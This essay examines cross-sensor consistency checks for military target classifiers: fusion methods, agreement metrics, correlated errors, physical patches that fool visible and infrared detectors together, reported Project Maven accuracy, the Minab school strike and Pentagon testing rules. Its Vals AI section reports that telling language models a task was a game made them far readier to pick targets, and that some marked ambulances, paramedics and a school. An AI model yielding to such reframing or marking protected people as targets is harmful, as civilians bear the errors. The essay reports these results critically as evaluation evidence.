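A second sensor can reveal errors that a classifier's confidence score does not. If a radar classifier labels a vehicle "tank" and an infrared classifier labels the same vehicle "civilian truck", at least one is wrong, and the system can send the case to an analyst. Cross-sensor consistency is the degree to which classifiers using different sensors agree about the same object. Checking it is less useful the more often the classifiers make the same mistake.

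### From combined decisions to learned fusion

Military interest in second sources is older than deep networks. *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation, Autocorrelation, and Sample Size* (Leap, 2004) cites 1998 US Air Force guidance that warns against striking targets based on a single intelligence source.

Early fusion systems combined the outputs of classifiers that already worked on their own. Rizvi, Lakew and Nasrabadi (2002), in *Fusion of ATR classifiers*, tried several methods, such as averaging, and improved on the best single classifier by more than 5 per cent. *Fusion of FLIR automatic target recognition algorithms* (2003) explains that a gain can be expected only when each classifier learns something about the targets that the others miss. That work combined algorithms for infrared images, but the same condition applies to combining sensors.

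Later methods also combine information before any classifier chooses a label. *Credible Remote Sensing Scene Classification Using Evidential Fusion on Aerial-Ground Dual-view Images* (2023) compares three levels of fusion on paired aerial and ground photographs. Data-level fusion combines the raw images, for example by stacking the colour channels of both photographs into one six-channel image. Feature-level fusion joins the measurements a network extracts from each image. Decision-level fusion combines the class probabilities from complete classifiers, for example by adding or multiplying them.

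Data-level fusion needs images that line up pixel by pixel, which is hard to achieve with a radar and a camera because layover shifts the tops of objects in the radar image. Feature-level fusion can learn combinations, such as a hot spot that coincides with a particular outline. Decision-level fusion loses that detail but keeps a separate label for each sensor. A network that fuses data or features produces only one label, so developers who want to check whether the sensors agree also have to run a separate classifier for each one.

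### Bayes' rule for two sensors

Let x1 and x2 be the images from two sensors. The probability that the object belongs to class y is

P(y | x1, x2) = P(y) P(x1, x2 | y) / Σk P(k) P(x1, x2 | k)

Estimating P(x1, x2 | y) directly would take a large number of paired images. Many fusion methods avoid this by assuming conditional independence:

P(x1, x2 | y) = P(x1 | y) P(x2 | y)

Under this assumption, among vehicles of one class, knowing the radar image doesn't help to predict the infrared image, so the likelihood ratios from the two sensors can be multiplied. On the road where 1 truck in 20 is military, a radar chip that favours "military" by 4 to 1 gave a probability of 17 per cent. If an infrared image also favours "military" by 4 to 1, the odds become 16 to 19, a probability of 46 per cent. But if the second classifier responds to the same misleading feature as the first, it adds no information,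 and the probability is still 17 per cent.

Leap simulated friendly and hostile targets, gave each of two classifiers its own measurements, and varied the correlation between the two sets of measurements. Two of his four fusion methods assumed independence. Correlation barely affected their accuracy, but in every problem at least one of the other methods did better. In one problem, the minimum error rate rose until the correlation reached 0.84 and then fell, ending below its starting value at 0.99. This can happen because a method that compares the measurements can cancel out noise that affects both, which a check that compares only the final labels can't do.

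Nausner and Hubner (2026), in *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion*, used Bayes' rule to classify simulated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Some of their sensors identified the type of threat, while others detected only that something was there. The system also used a regional prior, which gives the probability of each type in a given kind of place, such as grassland or a road junction. For comparison, they classified the threat from each sensor separately and took a majority vote.

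In a simple scenario with three types and seven sensors, Bayes' rule was 95.1 per cent accurate and the vote 79.3 per cent. F1 was about 95 per cent for every type under Bayes' rule, because the scenario was symmetric across types. The table gives results for a harder scenario, in which only one of the six sensors reported the type.

| Measure (per cent) | Bayes' rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
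| Accuracy | 77.3 | 67.6 |
| F1, type A | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| F1, type B | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| F1, type C | 76.2 | 66.3 |
| F1, type D | 68.1 | 35.5 |

Most of the advantage comes from types C and D.

Both methods tolerated moderate clutter (false detections from the sensors) but became much less accurate in heavy clutter. They also tolerated moderate errors in the priors, with accuracy falling sharply only when the regional priors and the assumed detection rates were both badly wrong. In the harder scenario, the regional prior gave types C and D zero probability on grassland, which no amount of sensor evidence can raise. This did no harm in the simulation because objects appeared where the prior made them likely, but an opponent could put them elsewhere.

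Nausner and Hubner call conditional independence a very strong assumption that needs testing on real data. Their simulation appears to generate each sensor's reading separately, so it can't show what happens when the sensors share a cause of error.

### Measures of consistency

The simplest measure is label agreement, the share A of objects that receive the same label from both classifiers. It can be high by chance if one label is common. Let q1(k) and q2(k) be the shares of objects that each classifier assigns to class k. Unrelated classifiers would agree on a share A₀ of the objects, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

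A₀ = Σk q1(k) q2(k)

κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If both classifiers labelled 90 per cent of vehicles "civilian" and 10 per cent "military", they would agree on 82 per cent by chance. An observed agreement of 90 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Labels can agree while the underlying probabilities differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two sets of class probabilities, p1 and p2, with their average m:

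D = ½ Σk p1(k) log₂[p1(k)/m(k)] + ½ Σk p2(k) log₂[p2(k)/m(k)]

D ranges from 0 when the probabilities are identical to 1 when no class gets probability from both classifiers. Suppose both classifiers give "tank" 0.55, but one gives "military truck" 0.40 and "civilian truck" 0.05, while the other reverses those two values. The labels agree, but D is 0.22. Unlike kappa, D can be computed for a single object. It is meaningful only if both classifiers' scores are calibrated.

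None of these measures requires the true class, so an operator can calculate them in use. They also can't show whether the classifiers are right. For that, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied kappa to which items each system gets wrong, a measure called error consistency. Let C be the share of objects on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and let a1 and a2 be their accuracies. Then

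C₀ = a1a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

error consistency = (C − C₀) / (1 − C₀)

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two classifiers are equally accurate, their error consistency equals a copying probability. A value of 0.5 would result if one classifier copied the other's success or failure half the time and was otherwise independent of it.

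Error consistency is harder to interpret when the classifiers' accuracies differ. If one classifier is 95 per cent accurate and the other is 80 per cent accurate, their error consistency can't exceed 0.35, even if the first never errs on an object that the second gets right. If one classifier makes no errors in the test, the value is zero whatever the other does. Estimates from small tests are also unreliable. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and wider for very accurate classifiers. A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate makes only about 20 errors on 400 images.

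When both classifiers are wrong, a consistency check raises an alarm only if they choose different labels. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people and neural networks using misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same class when both are wrong. They also warn that two systems can look alike on easy images because errors are rare. A high agreement rate in clear weather is therefore weak evidence of how similarly two classifiers will behave in smoke or snow.

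### Agreeing and being right

Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on a share e of objects, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share on which both are wrong is

e² + ρ e(1 − e)

The table shows the result when each is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

| Share of objects (per cent) | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25 | 92.625 |
| Exactly one wrong | 9.5 | 4.75 |
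| Both wrong | 0.25 | 2.625 |

When their errors are correlated, the two sensors disagree half as often, which raises fewer alarms, and are both wrong about ten times as often. If there are only two classes, they give the same label whenever both are wrong. Label agreement therefore rises from 90.5 to about 95.3 per cent, while the share of agreed labels that are wrong rises from 0.3 to 2.8 per cent. Someone who chose between pairs of sensors by agreement rate would pick the less reliable pair.

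Errors from two classifiers with dissimilar sensors can have a correlation of about 0.5 if both classifiers often fail in the same difficult condition, even one that affects few vehicles. Suppose 3 per cent of vehicles stand under trees, where each classifier is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Elsewhere each is wrong 2.4 per cent of the time, and within each setting the errors are independent. Each classifier still has an overall error rate of 5 per cent, but the correlation across all vehicles is 0.47.

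Correlation between the classifiers' errors also weakens a rule that requires both to declare a target. *The effects of correlation on the performance of ATR systems* (Schubert, Thorsen and Oxley, 2009) derives exact performance curves for this rule and for one that accepts either declaration. The classifier in the earlier example had 95 per cent recall and declared 2 per cent of civilian vehicles to be targets, so its precision was 32 per cent with a hundred civilian vehicles per target. Requiring a second, equally good classifier to agree raises precision to 96 per cent if their errors are independent, but only to 48 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

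### Fusion results on paired images

In *FDCT*, Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2025) fused images at the feature level. Their network extracts coarse and fine features from each image, aligns the two sets and then classifies the object. They compared it with a standard network, ResNet-50, trained on each sensor alone.

| Dataset (accuracy in per cent) | First sensor | Second sensor | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
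| DSIAC, military and civilian vehicles | 98.1 (mid-wave infrared) | 98.7 (visible) | 99.3 |
| VAIS, ships | 88.0 (infrared) | 87.0 (visible) | 96.8 |
| VEDAI, mostly vehicles seen from above | 86.1 (infrared) | 82.3 (visible) | 98.0 |
| FLIR ATR, mostly military vehicles | 84.3 (mid-wave infrared) | 91.4 (long-wave infrared) | 94.7 |

The fused network did better on every class of ship and on nearly every class in DSIAC. In VEDAI, it improved most on trucks, tractors, vans, boats and a mixed "others" class.

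The fused network also has a different design, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the second sensor. Three other fusion methods scored only 86.7 to 90.1 per cent on VEDAI, so most of FDCT's 12-point gain there depends on how it fuses the images. The tests also split each dataset at random into training and test images. DSIAC contains hundreds of thousands of video frames, so its test images probably closely resemble some training images. FLIR ATR contains only 461 image pairs, about 92 of them for testing, and the fused network's lead over the better single sensor amounts to about three images.

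Combining radar with optical images has been harder. *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (Liu, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) reports a competition on ten classes of civilian vehicle. The best team using radar alone reached 34.6 per cent accuracy and the best using both sensors reached 46.9 per cent, but these were different teams with different methods. The organisers' own simple network provides a closer comparison, and its accuracy rose only from 15.9 to 19.2 per cent when optical images were added. Part of the difficulty was that sedans made up 82 per cent of the training pairs but only 10 per cent of the test. *Multi-Modal Domain Fusion for Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification* (2022) reports that the best scores in the following year's competition were 36.4 per cent with radar and 51.1 per cent with both sensors.

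### How consistency checks fail

A comparison is valid only if both sensors are observing the same object. In a row of parked vehicles, an alignment error of a few metres can lead the system to compare the radar image of a truck with the infrared image of the car beside it. The labels may then disagree even though both are correct, which causes a false alarm.

Time lag has the same effect on moving objects. Sakellariou, Votis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps*, combined a thermal camera, an optical camera and a radar to tell drones from birds and other false alarms. They matched camera and radar detections up to half a second apart, in which time a drone flying at 14 metres per second moves 7 metres. They consider this negligible at ranges of hundreds of metres, but it could cause detections of different drones in a swarm to be paired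 or, because 7 metres is longer than a car, detections of different vehicles on a road. They also paired each camera detection with the closest radar detection that had the same true label. A system in use doesn't know the true labels, so it would produce wrong pairs that this test left out.

The drone classifier's F1, averaged over both classes, rose from 91 per cent with the thermal camera to 93 with both cameras and 95 with all three sensors. But the number of test samples fell from 3,209 to 2,662 and then to 1,956, because Sakellariou and colleagues discarded detections that had no match in the other sensors being used. The samples that all three sensors detected may have been easier to classify, which could explain some of the improvement.

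For drones, the three-sensor system had a recall of 97 per cent and a precision of 82 per cent. It identified 422 of the 435 drone samples that remained, but the thermal test had contained 1,045. Counting every unmatched sample as a miss would put recall at about 40 per cent. That measure is too harsh, since the system could fall back on one or two sensors, as the researchers recommend. But the difference shows why a consistency report should include the number of objects the system could not compare.

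When two classifiers share training data, they can make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it. If developers collect paired images, both classifiers learn from the same individual vehicles on the same ground. Both can then learn to rely on the background and fail at a new site. If the class list lacks a new missile launcher, neither classifier can name it, and both may call it a truck because of its shape. A wrong label in a shared training set also trains both classifiers to make the same mistake.

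Some methods train one sensor's classifier to match data from another sensor. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) trained a radar classifier to match references made from optical images. Accuracy over seven vehicle classes was 52.2 per cent, compared with 41.1 for a general vision network with its weights left unchanged. The paper recommends a stronger test, with optical references from different vehicles, places or collections than the radar training images. The method may help a radar classifier that works alone. It could also make the radar classifier's errors more like those of an optical classifier, which would make it less useful as a check, but the experiment did not measure how similar the errors were.

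### One change that misleads two sensors

An alteration that affects only one sensor should make the two sensors' results differ. For example, a printed pattern may mislead a camera but have little effect on the heat a vehicle emits. Since 2023, however, researchers have reported physical changes that mislead visible and infrared detectors together. Both sensors observe the same outer surface, so one alteration can change the light that surface reflects and the heat it radiates.

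In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested such a change on detectors that take a visible and an infrared image as a pair. They report that it deceived current detectors across several simulated environments. They criticise earlier attempts for depending on surface temperature, which varies with sunlight, wind and the state of the vehicle. This suggests some of the earlier alterations would be unreliable outdoors.

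The new result also comes from simulation, so it shows that two sensors can share a weakness, but not how often the change would work on a real vehicle. Huang and colleagues attacked detectors that fuse the two images, not two independent classifiers with an alarm for disagreement. They tried to lower the detector's confidence that a target was present. If both sensors miss a vehicle, there are no labels to compare, and a check that starts from detected objects never runs.

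Sami and colleagues included a constraint intended to make their fusion network more resistant to attack, but they report accuracies only for unaltered images. The MEC-Patch experiments did not include radar. Radar might provide a more independent check on two cameras because it responds to metal surfaces and their angles, but the public evidence on altering real vehicles to change how they appear on radar is also limited to simulation.

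### When disagreement is a useful warning

If two sensors give the same object labels that can't both be true, at least one label is wrong. Disagreement can therefore reveal an error even when nobody knows the true class, though it doesn't show which sensor to trust. The check is most useful when a problem affects only one sensor, such as fog in front of a camera, and when the system has correctly matched the detections from both sensors.

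A fused label can hide the warning given by a disagreement between sensors. Suppose the radar classifier gives "tank" a probability of 99.9 per cent, the infrared classifier gives it 10 per cent, and the only alternative is "truck", with both equally common. Bayes' rule combines these into a 99.1 per cent probability of a tank. The infrared result barely lowers the fused probability, even if the radar classifier is overconfident. A system should therefore record the disagreement separately from the fused result.

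Disagreement between sensors is weak evidence of deliberate deception. In the correlated example, the sensors disagree on 4.75 per cent of ordinary vehicles. If one vehicle in 1,000 has been altered in a way that always misleads exactly one sensor, only about 2 per cent of disagreements will involve altered vehicles. The rest will still be worth reviewing as possible classification errors, if analysts have time.

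Agreement between the two classifiers proves much less than disagreement does. It is reassuring if labelled tests have shown that they are rarely wrong together under similar conditions, on vehicles and sites absent from both training sets. It adds little when both sensors have a poor view, when the vehicle may be of a type not on the classifiers' list, or when an opponent could have altered the surface that both sensors observe.

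None of these studies validated a cross-sensor check in military operations. The drone experiment came closest to field use, but its recordings came from a single three-day campaign and were analysed offline. A field test would have to count joint errors directly, including objects that both sensors missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two classifiers are both wrong on fewer than 0.25 per cent of objects, testers would need about 1,200 independent objects with no joint errors. They would need a separate sample of that size for each condition, such as snow or tree cover, in which they wanted to rely on the classifiers' agreement.

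## Results from military tests and operations since 2017

Armed forces seldom publish how accurate their target classifiers are. The main public figures since 2017 are American and come from officials' remarks, journalists' interviews and a book. None was published with its test data. In several of these accounts, accuracy was much lower when the place, sensor or weather changed.

### Project Maven's first deployment

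The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts identify objects in drone video. That December, the team tried its first algorithms at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. After a few days, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The figure was about 80 per cent just over a week into the trial, by which time the developers had revised the algorithm six times.

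Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the revisions were necessary because the site differed from the training video. The team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the Middle East, but a particular site might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals.

The improvement suggests that developers can quickly recover some accuracy once they have images from a new place. It is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would work in the next place, because the team tuned it to this one and may have measured the gain on video very similar to the video they had just trained it on. The 80 per cent could be precision or recall. Software that missed half the people in view could still have a precision of 80 per cent. The article does not give the number of objects or separate results for people, cars and buildings.

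IBTimes UK repeated the figure as 80 per cent accuracy in identifying "targets". That is a much stronger claim, since most people, cars and buildings in a drone video are not targets.

In August 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested a later version at a base in North Carolina. The software found a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket destroyed it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg feature, describes this as the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified. A single success is compatible with an error rate of up to 95 per cent. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) favours wider military use of such software but says this test "did not go especially well".

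### The Air Force missile test

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target classifier. The algorithm performed well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence was 90 percent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

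The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change caused the poor performance. The angle is a plausible main cause, since the networks tested on ATRNet-STAR lost far more accuracy at new depression angles than on a new radar band. But Simpson did not name the two sensors, and switching from a radar to a camera, for example, would change the images far more than switching between two radar bands.

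The 25 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without the number of classes. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time with four classes, but only 2.5 per cent of the time with 40. Simpson gave no sample size and no exact accuracy for the original angle.

The gap between confidence and accuracy worried Simpson more than the accuracy itself. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, similarly attributes such failures to developers training on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Armed forces often have plenty of overhead images but few from other angles, because the other angles were not useful on the battlefield. Simpson still wanted the Air Force to continue developing AI for target detection.

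### Snow, jungle and damaged tanks

In 2024, Bloomberg reported that human analysts were right 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent or less in snow.

Two later accounts disagree about what the comparison measured. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, writes that soldiers using several types of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same percentages for "objects". If the figures are for tanks, they describe recall for one large and distinctive class, and results for smaller vehicles could be worse. If they are for all objects, Maven may have recognised tanks more than 60 per cent of the time. Without Bloomberg's own wording, the figures can't be reliably cited as a tank-recognition rate.

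Neither version gives the analysts' accuracy in snow. If their accuracy also fell steeply, the snow had probably hidden the vehicles from both the analysts and Maven. If it stayed near 84 per cent, the images still contained enough information, and Maven had failed to use it. More winter training images would help much more in the second case.

The newest public figures come from *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven. It reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models may have relied on the background, as classifiers did in the radar benchmarks, but trees may also have hidden the people, or the people may have dressed differently. Masking the background in both sets of images would help to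 separate these explanations.

The newly public figures may come from old tests. American forces left Afghanistan in August 2021, so the 70 per cent figure is probably for a model from before then. No accuracy figure for the version of Maven in use in 2026 appears to be public.

According to the review, the algorithms also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A developer could add images of such wrecks to the "tank" class, but the system would then flag tanks that can no longer fight. A separate class for wrecks would be more useful if the developer could collect enough examples. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, by the review's account.

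### Decoys, camouflage and altered aircraft in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many accounts of deception but hardly any measurements of how it affects classifiers. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukrainian officials said Russian drones had spotted the decoys and passed on their positions. The episode is evidence that decoys work, but it doesn't show that they deceive classifiers, because the people watching the drone video could have made the mistake without an algorithm.

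Satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings and bodies. Commentators suggested that the tyres might protect the aircraft from small drones or confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored image. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. She gave no error rate and named no model. Her statement does not establish why Russian crews put the tyres there or whether any weapon missed because of them.

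Tyres placed on aircraft would count as an adversarial perturbation if the crews chose them for their effect on an algorithm. Whatever the crews' reason, a developer would start fixing the problem with images of tyre-covered aircraft, but the crews could then switch to something else.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the use of AI in Ukraine as partial, with AI supporting functions such as target recognition, tracking and navigation on the final approach to a target. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones in one test selected and attacked targets without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Officially, Ukraine fields no such systems and prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception, though it is unclear how that rule applies to AI-assisted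 navigation close to the target.

Even if the test took place as Kokhanovskyy described, it would not show how well the drones distinguished targets from other objects. Measuring that would require a count of the vehicles and people they passed over, as well as those they attacked. Matviyuk, another Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". He gave this limit without published trials to support it, but he has a commercial interest in claiming that the technology can do more.

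### The strike on the school in Minab

A classifier can label an object correctly even if the object is not a lawful target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

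The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, Bloomberg reported that outdated intelligence and excessive reliance on the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, both played a part. The role of AI remains in dispute. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but that does not explain how the school got onto a target list.

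None of these accounts describes a classifier mislabelling the building. "Building" would have been a correct label before and after the wall went up. The building's use changed, and a classifier that names objects cannot determine use from an outline. A target record should therefore show when someone last checked the site's use, separately from the object's label and the classifier's confidence in that label.

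Such checks take time, and the number of proposed targets has grown. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, within the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check targets was eroding. At 5,000 a day, a new target arrives about every 17 seconds. If each check takes ten minutes, about 35 people have to be checking targets at all times.

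### What the Vals AI study measured

In November 2026, the research company Vals AI published tests of how general-purpose AI models respond when asked to pick out military targets. These models accept text and images and were not trained specifically as target classifiers. The news report *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) emphasised the models' willingness to answer, while NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* emphasised their mistakes. The study covered both, but it did not measure accuracy in combat.

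Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models. They built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with about 200 camera views from attack and reconnaissance drones, and used an image model to make the scenes look more realistic. They also used real drone footage from YouTube. According to Albeu, Vals AI says the study does not measure targeting accuracy under real combat conditions or on drone hardware, where current models would be too slow.

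The main percentages for the drone scenes measure how often a model was willing to choose at least one target, whether or not the choice was right. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 71 per cent of trials and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 per cent, but in 92 per cent when the researchers said the images came from a computer game. That change in the prompt made the model more willing to answer, but the result does not show whether it became better or worse at recognising vehicles.

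The researchers also found that some models repeatedly marked civilian vehicles, paramedics treating the wounded, and ambulances as targets, while others failed to treat surrendering soldiers or journalists in marked vests as protected. These models misidentified people or objects, or misjudged their legal status. Calculating a false-declaration rate would also require the total number of civilians and protected people in the scenes, and calculating recall would require the number of military targets the models missed.

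In a separate test, the researchers gave the models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to identify military targets. One image shows a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of ordinary trials and in 72 per cent of trials where it was told the task was a game. Outdated images can't explain this result, because the wall was already there when the images were taken.

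Even this measure mixes willingness to answer with error, because the reported rate is the share of trials in which a model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that include the school. Suppose one model answers 10 per cent of the time and marks the school in every answer, for a rate of 10 per cent. Another answers every time and marks the school in 40 per cent of its answers, for a rate of 40 per cent. The first model looks safer and does less harm in that test, but it is much worse at recognising that the school is not a target. If a different prompt makes it answer every time, its rate rises to 100 per cent.

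Anthropic's spokesperson said that the evaluation assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation, and that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that its rules prohibit the uses that Vals simulated. Both companies said they were developing further safeguards. Better safeguards would reduce the share of requests that a model answers, but not necessarily the share of those answers that contain recognition errors, so a military customer with different access would still need to test for such errors.

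### What official rules ask of testing

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version was published in 2023. It requires realistic testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected against opponents who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. After a software change, developers must test again to confirm that safety features still work. Under that rule, a team that revised an algorithm six times in eight days could not rely on the first test result alone.

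The directive applies to weapon systems. It is less clear whether it covers software that suggests targets to people, even if those suggestions lead to strikes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system would require a new definition. A separate Pentagon manual from December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which typical users operate a system under realistic conditions.

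On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the testing requirements have changed.

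A Pentagon memorandum of October 2026 is meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. The announcement, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States: Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment*, tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to use relevant test data from earlier decisions. After a weapons safety review, the services may not review the same system again in the same configuration and role unless a significant change has created a new risk. For a target classifier, snow or a new viewing angle can be such a change even when the equipment and its purpose are the same. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, but a broader policy with the same wording would need to state explicitly that changes in conditions can count.

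The Pentagon also has six tenets for responsible AI, which it issued in a 2021 memo and which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department applied them in a report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials about ten AI projects, out of more than 300, with uses such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main answers:

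| Answer from officials | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

A team that tests carefully will find more problems than one that does not, so the six projects with known risks are not necessarily the worst. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because a classifier's accuracy can fall after deployment even if its software doesn't change. The ten selected projects, some of which were at an early stage, can't show how common these problems are across the department. The GAO did not measure the accuracy of any system.

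Staffing limits what the department can check. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for these tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete in April. The division's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

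An earlier GAO report on weapons testing in general found that Pentagon policies mostly did not require practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting users' feedback throughout. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* notes that the gap was largest in the programmes that account for most spending on weapons. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations.

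These rules include many appropriate requirements but omit the details needed to check a claim of robustness. The directive requires testing under realistic conditions but sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of independent vehicles. It also does not require separate results for civilian vehicles in snow or for vehicles at sites absent from the training data. A programme could therefore satisfy the general wording by reporting an average over easy conditions. The requirement to test against adaptive opponents goes beyond most published attack studies, and DARPA's SABER programme is meant to develop teams that can carry out such tests.

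### Fielding early or testing first

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend deploying AI decision-support software to command centres early, during real operations, so that users develop good practices and engineers learn what fails. Their main example is the 18th Airborne Corps, which kept working on the Maven Smart System after the disappointing test in 2020. By 2022, a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is strong evidence that the work took less labour, but it doesn't show whether the smaller team chose targets as accurately.

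Shanahan's account of 2017 supports their argument more directly, because the algorithm improved with video that the developers could not have obtained without deploying it. Testing every combination of conditions in advance is also impractical. Ten vehicle classes, four kinds of terrain and two seasons make 80 combinations. Showing an error rate below about 1 per cent would take 300 independent vehicles per combination, even if no errors occurred, so a full test would need 24,000 vehicles. Delay may also leave soldiers without a tool that would have found a real threat.

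Critics reply that civilians are harmed by the errors from which developers learn. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) describes a paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who argue that if commercial AI models were adapted for military use, bad data would make civilians more likely to be targeted and adversaries could easily manipulate the models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that AI companies largely set their own safety standards for language models, and that their pre-release tests do not cover international law or military decisions. On this view, even a model with a good general safety record needs to be tested in the role and conditions in which soldiers will use it.

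Learning from use also depends on finding the errors. In the 2017 trial, analysts corrected the software's labels while watching the same video, so they could see many mistakes within seconds. After a strike, finding a mistake requires someone to investigate who or what was there. Air Force Times cites reports that the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent in early 2026 and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Fewer investigations give developers fewer true labels for the errors that matter most, which weakens the argument for learning in the field.

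Some uses can reveal a classifier's errors without putting anyone at risk. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that when a system is used narrowly, operators have a good sense of what its results should be and can question it when they differ. For example, analysts could count vehicles at a new site while the classifier labels the same images, with its labels hidden from the analysts and kept out of strike decisions. If its accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent there, as it reportedly did between Afghanistan and the Philippines, the developers would find out before commanders relied on it. They would also have local images for retraining it, but would need to set aside some showing different vehicles to test whether the retraining worked.
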